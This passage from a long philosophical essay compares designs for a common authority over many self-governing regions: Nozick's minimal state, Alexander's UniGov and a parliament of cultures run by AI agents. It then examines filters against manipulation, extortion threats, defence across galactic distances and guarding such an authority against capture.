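One critic complained that Alexander had invented a government that solves every problem without saying who runs it. The critic asked who would serve in the army and command it, and who would choose the teachers and write the lessons. The islanders pay taxes but seem to have no vote. The critic added that a self-supporting community has to be fairly large, so people might put up with one they disliked because it made the goods they needed. These are good objections. But the story does show how many powers a government would need to make leaving a real option, so the critic went too far in concluding that a story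 with a wizard and empty land can teach us nothing about our own world.

Alexander doesn't present the archipelago as a practical plan either. The real world has no new frontier, and he notes that hardly any Americans move to Canada or even to another state because they prefer its policies.

The class may be UniGov's greatest power. It is supposed to give children a basic picture of the world without brainwashing them, but Agnes's abbess might say that a teacher who presents prayer as one option on a list has already taken a side. Even a slight bias could have a large effect over time. If the class led 2% of each generation outside the capital to move there, and their descendants all stayed, more than half of all people would live in the capital after 35 generations, without UniGov having used any force.

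Ramsahoye proposes an authority closer to a debating chamber. It would build on the Internet Government, an early-stage Society Library project in which people contribute research and arguments and the system represents perspectives instead of people. AI agents would speak for whole cultures, mediate disputes and look for solutions that address every legitimate concern, so that a majority couldn't simply outvote everyone else.

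Such a parliament could be very useful to regions that wanted to agree. If Agnes's order and Felix's city were arguing over smoke, their representatives could work through thousands of possible settlements in an afternoon. But somebody would still have to decide which cultures got a representative. If every culture had an equal voice, Konrad could gain more voices by dividing his order into ten slightly different ones. The agent that spoke for Meliha's culture might faithfully repeat her husband's views rather than hers. The parliament would also have no way to stop Konrad if he ignored its decision.

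| Design | Powers | Funding | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's minimal state | Force against violence, theft and fraud; enforcement of contracts | Fees for protection, or taxes | No agreed account of property, and no help for people who can't afford to leave |
| Alexander's UniGov | An army, pollution rules, limits on broadcasting, free exit and a class for every child | Contributions from communities, and taxes | Nobody outside UniGov controls the army or the class |
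| Ramsahoye's parliament of cultures | Debate, mediation and proposals | Not specified | It can't enforce anything, and dissenters within a culture may have no voice |

Ramsahoye doesn't expect the parliament to do everything, and would also have sovereign states evolve into something like a democratic world federation. Ramsahoye prefers voluntary cooperation wherever possible, but says that if an expansionist culture became too persuasive for the others to contain, they would have to exclude or even eliminate it. An authority with that power would be far more dangerous than a parliament that only debates.

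### Influence without force

An army can keep Konrad out of Agnes's valley, but it can't do much about a song from Felix's city that all her novices want to hear.

In *Utopia's Garden, World, and Wall*, Hanson (2020) imagines a human quarter in a city full of strange aliens. The humans can't support themselves, so they have to trade with the aliens and work in their organisations, but they don't understand the aliens well enough to trust them. Hanson thinks the residents of any utopia in a larger world have the same three concerns. Their garden is the life they share, their world is the wider society in which they have a little influence, and their wall is the way they deal with outsiders. Gardens differ too much for general advice about them to be very useful, but people with very different gardens might do well with similar walls.

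One safeguard he recommends is paying for results. Agnes's order could buy medical care from the city and pay only for patients who recovered. The nuns wouldn't have to judge the doctors' methods or share their outlook, and the same contract would work with any other region. This is a sensible way to trade with people you don't trust. But a novice who gets on well with her doctor may still come home wanting to learn to dance, because the contract doesn't control what other influences reach the order.

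Ramsahoye's way of sorting futures, by the strength of cultures and the openness of borders, builds on Hanson's scheme and gives four outcomes.

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cultures | Meta-dystopian enclosure: regions keep their character, but people can't leave | Meta-utopian uplift: people and ideas move freely, and the cultures survive |
| Weak cultures | Cultural collapse: regions lose their character, and nothing new arrives | Monocultural takeover: one culture replaces all the others |

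Collapse gets the least attention, but it could last a very long time. Ramsahoye compares it to western Europe after the fall of Rome, which recovered partly through contact with Islamic and Byzantine scholars who had preserved and developed Greek philosophy. If every region had stagnated behind a closed border, none could help the others recover in this way.

A takeover could happen without conquest. An idea might win simply because it spread well, whether or not it improved anyone's life. A powerful state could also use AI to write propaganda that targets each person's weaknesses, and people might feel that they had freely changed their minds. Agnes's novices could then all leave for the city without being forced, and each would sincerely say that she had decided for herself.

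A region can keep out a foreign culture by closing its border and filtering the news, but the same measures can also trap residents, silence their disagreements and stop them from learning from anyone else. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote this part of Ramsahoye's article, calls this the symmetry problem. Competition makes the problem worse because, if open regions keep getting absorbed, the surviving regions will increasingly be the most closed ones, even if hardly anybody wanted to live in a closed region.

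Even a very accurate filter wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose 10,000 messages reach the order in a year, of which 100 are manipulative and 9,900 are honest. A filter that caught 99% of the manipulative messages and wrongly stopped 5% of the honest ones would block 594 messages, 495 of them honest. One of those might be the letter that would have told Runa's daughter about the city. One manipulative message would still get through, and it could spread through the order if everyone who read it passed it on.

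Filtering by method might work better than filtering by subject. The order could admit a plain account of city life and block one that a machine wrote to exploit a particular novice's loneliness. Aggarwal leaves open whether anyone could make defences that selective. Somebody would also have to run the filter, and Meliha's elders would be tempted to count anything that persuaded her as manipulation.

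*Stratified Utopia* accepts much heavier filtering. Its firewalls would preserve the meaning of ordinary life and stop outsiders from changing people's values by offering trades, sending arguments or just revealing their own existence. The essay also suggests copying someone partway through life, so that one copy can stay while the other moves to a stranger region.

Copying doesn't help the one who stays and still knows nothing about the other regions. Her approval can't count as endorsement on reflection, because the firewall hides what she would need to reflect on. Alexander's class for children would teach her what it hides, so a world can't have both that class and a complete firewall. An adult who had seen the other regions could reasonably choose to live behind a firewall, and even to forget what she had seen, but her children would not have made that choice.

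### Threats

The borders that protect people from one another also create places where someone could do dreadful things undisturbed. A ruthless group could use that freedom to bargain with others.

In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat a lot of them unless he hands over some of his resources. If he refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he gives in, she spends his resources on things he thinks are worthless. Either way, Bob is likely to think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

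Suppose Miriam and her friends own 100 galaxies, and Konrad says he will fill one of his own with suffering minds unless they give him 20. If they consider that suffering as bad as losing 50 galaxies, giving him the 20 looks like the better choice. But then somebody else can make the same threat next year. A firm policy of never giving in would remove the reason to threaten them, if everyone believed it. But Konrad might not believe it, or might carry out the threat to frighten his next victim. Decent people are at a disadvantage because they are less willing to make such threats themselves. They could lose most of what they own without anyone ever carrying out a threat.

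The damage depends heavily on how much bad uses of resources count relative to good ones. Suppose people use 99% of all resources well, and 1% goes to carrying out threats. If each bad use cancels an equal amount of good, the future scores 98 out of a possible 100. If bad uses count ten times as much, it scores 89. If they count a hundred times as much, it scores −1, which means the future as a whole is worse than nothing.

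Views that set a limit on value can be even more sensitive to carried-out threats. If a view limits good and bad separately, such threats could push the bad to its limit, and if that limit is as far from zero as the limit on good, the future is worth nothing at best. If a view subtracts the bad from the good before applying a limit, and doesn't give the bad much extra weight, a mostly-great future remains likely. Forethought is very unsure which view is right and concludes that preventing threats is worth a lot of effort, even if that requires large sacrifices. It adds that little public research exists, partly because people worry that writing about threats will encourage them.

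Forethought doubts that everyone would agree to let the common authority enforce an effective law against threats, or that such a law would last. The law would also be hard to write. Konrad could avoid saying "unless" and announce that he plans to build the suffering minds because he likes them, then wait for an offer. To convict him, a court would have to know whether he would build them if nobody else cared.

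Banning torture outright is easier, because the court needn't know Konrad's motives. But people abhor many other things. Konrad could threaten Otto by making copies of the dead, or threaten the abbess by printing insulting versions of her scriptures, and other people do both for perfectly good reasons. If the authority banned everything that somebody couldn't bear, very few ways of life would remain legal. The best available rule may be to ban the worst acts everywhere and accept that people can still extort one another by other means.

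### Does distance protect regions?

Distance gives little protection on Earth, where a missile can reach almost any place in under an hour. It gives none in simulated worlds, because whoever controls the hardware can change or switch off every region running on it. Distance in space would give much more protection against some kinds of attack.

Suppose Konrad sends a fleet to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. The light from its departure arrives before the fleet does, so people there who are watching have some warning.

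| Speed of the fleet | Warning in Andromeda | Warning at the nearest star |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the speed of light | About 280,000 years | Under six months |
| 99.9% of the speed of light | About 2,500 years | About a day and a half |
| The speed of light (a beam or a message) | None | None |

Konrad also has to plan with old information, because he sees Andromeda as it was 2.5 million years ago. His fleet needs at least another 2.5 million years to get there, so the defenders have more than five million years to prepare in ways he can't see when he sets out. They can also draw on whole galaxies' worth of nearby energy, while he has only what his ships can carry or gather on arrival.

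Conquering a distant, well-defended galaxy therefore looks very hard, but destroying things may be easier. A projectile doesn't have to slow down, and a planet can't dodge it. A small machine that could copy itself might arrive unnoticed and build an army from local asteroids. A message needs no fuel and gives no warning, although its recipients can decline to read it. A collapse of empty space, if such a thing is possible, would be unstoppable, and the only places safe from it would be those so far away that the expansion of the universe kept it from ever reaching them.

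Distance makes a region easier to defend against armies, but it also makes the region harder for the authority to reach. If Andromeda's government started to torture its people, a rescue fleet would take as long to get there as an invading one, so the authority would have to station its own forces in Andromeda from the beginning. After a million years with no effective supervision, those forces might be ruling Andromeda themselves.

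### An authority that could rule everyone

An authority able to do all five tasks could defeat any region, inspect every workshop and speak to every child. It could use the same powers to force everyone into a single way of life, which the partition was supposed to prevent.

Nozick's answer is to give the shared authority very few functions. Rich people want political power partly because the state can make them richer, so a state that can't hand out favours isn't worth much to them. He argues that adding functions to protect the state from capture makes it "a more valuable prize". He is probably right about subsidies and licences. But an army that can beat any region is worth capturing even if the authority has few legal powers, including for someone like Konrad, who doesn't want UniGov's grants.

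Keeping the army small would help if the regions were roughly equal. Suppose 100 regions have one point of military strength each and lend the authority 5% of it. The authority would have 5 points, enough to stop any one region or a few acting together. If it turned on them, six regions could combine their remaining 5.7 points and win. But if Konrad's region had 40 of the 100 points, the others would have to lend the authority more than 40 of their 60 to stop him. They would keep fewer than 20, and could then resist the authority only with Konrad's help. Dividing resources roughly equally would therefore be safer as well as fairer.

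Neither of these limits works for experiments that could destroy everyone, because the authority has to find them before they happen. One suggestion is to put an automatic monitor in every region that instantly deletes any information unrelated to the danger and can only raise an alarm. This would be far less intrusive than an inspector who could search the order and arrest the abbess. But someone would have to write the list of dangers, and could later add to it.

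Dividing control among several guardians makes abuse less likely, but it can also make the authority too slow to act. Suppose each guardian has a 10% chance of supporting an abuse of power and a 10% chance of refusing to act in a real emergency.

| Guardians who must agree | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance of inaction in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One, acting alone | 10% | 10% |
| All five of five | 0.001% | 41% |
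| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Requiring three of the five guardians to agree greatly reduces both dangers and seems the most promising of the replies. But it depends on the guardians making their mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same AI adviser, or had grown up in the same capital, they might fail together, and the authority would be no safer than with only one guardian.

Regions could also rely on deterrence instead of a strong authority. Konrad might leave the valley alone if he knew that ten other regions would retaliate. But 100 regions form 4,950 pairs that could come into conflict. If deterrence had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing between each pair in a century, the chance that it held between all of them throughout the century would be about 0.7%. Retaliation for an attack from our galaxy on Andromeda would arrive more than five million years after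 the attackers had set out. Deterrence also requires threatening to do something terrible, so a world that relied on it would keep the danger that Forethought most wants to remove.

Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible. If so, the founders could build the authority's limits into the machines that carried out its orders, and no later ruler could use those machines for anything else. That would be much better than a written promise, but it would also preserve the founders' mistakes. If they had failed to recognise digital minds as persons, for example, the authority might go on returning Vera to her owners, and nobody could correct it.

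Even an authority that never abused its power would enforce rules that some people rejected. Nozick denied that this makes a minimal state biased. A law against rape is worse for would-be rapists than for anyone else, but they can't reasonably call it unfair, because there are good independent reasons for it. The same is true of a law against invasion. This is a strong moral argument, but it requires people to agree on which reasons are good, and Konrad thinks that saving souls is a better reason than any of Nozick's.

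Besides fair rules, Premise 6 requires that people be able to endorse their lives under them. Alexander imagines that most would. In his archipelago, Christians and atheists are proud of UniGov because it protects their communities from pressure to conform. Agnes could easily feel that way about an authority that kept Konrad out of her valley. It is harder to imagine this pride in parents who believe that the class will deprive their children of eternal life, or in anarchists who could never endorse living under any government, however little it did.

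Runa is somewhere in between. A silent satellite might not bother her if she only wanted to hear no engines, but it would spoil the valley if she wanted to live where no machine was watching. The authority could leave her valley unwatched, since a few people on foot are unlikely to build anything that could destroy the world, but that would make the valley a very good place for someone else to build such a thing.
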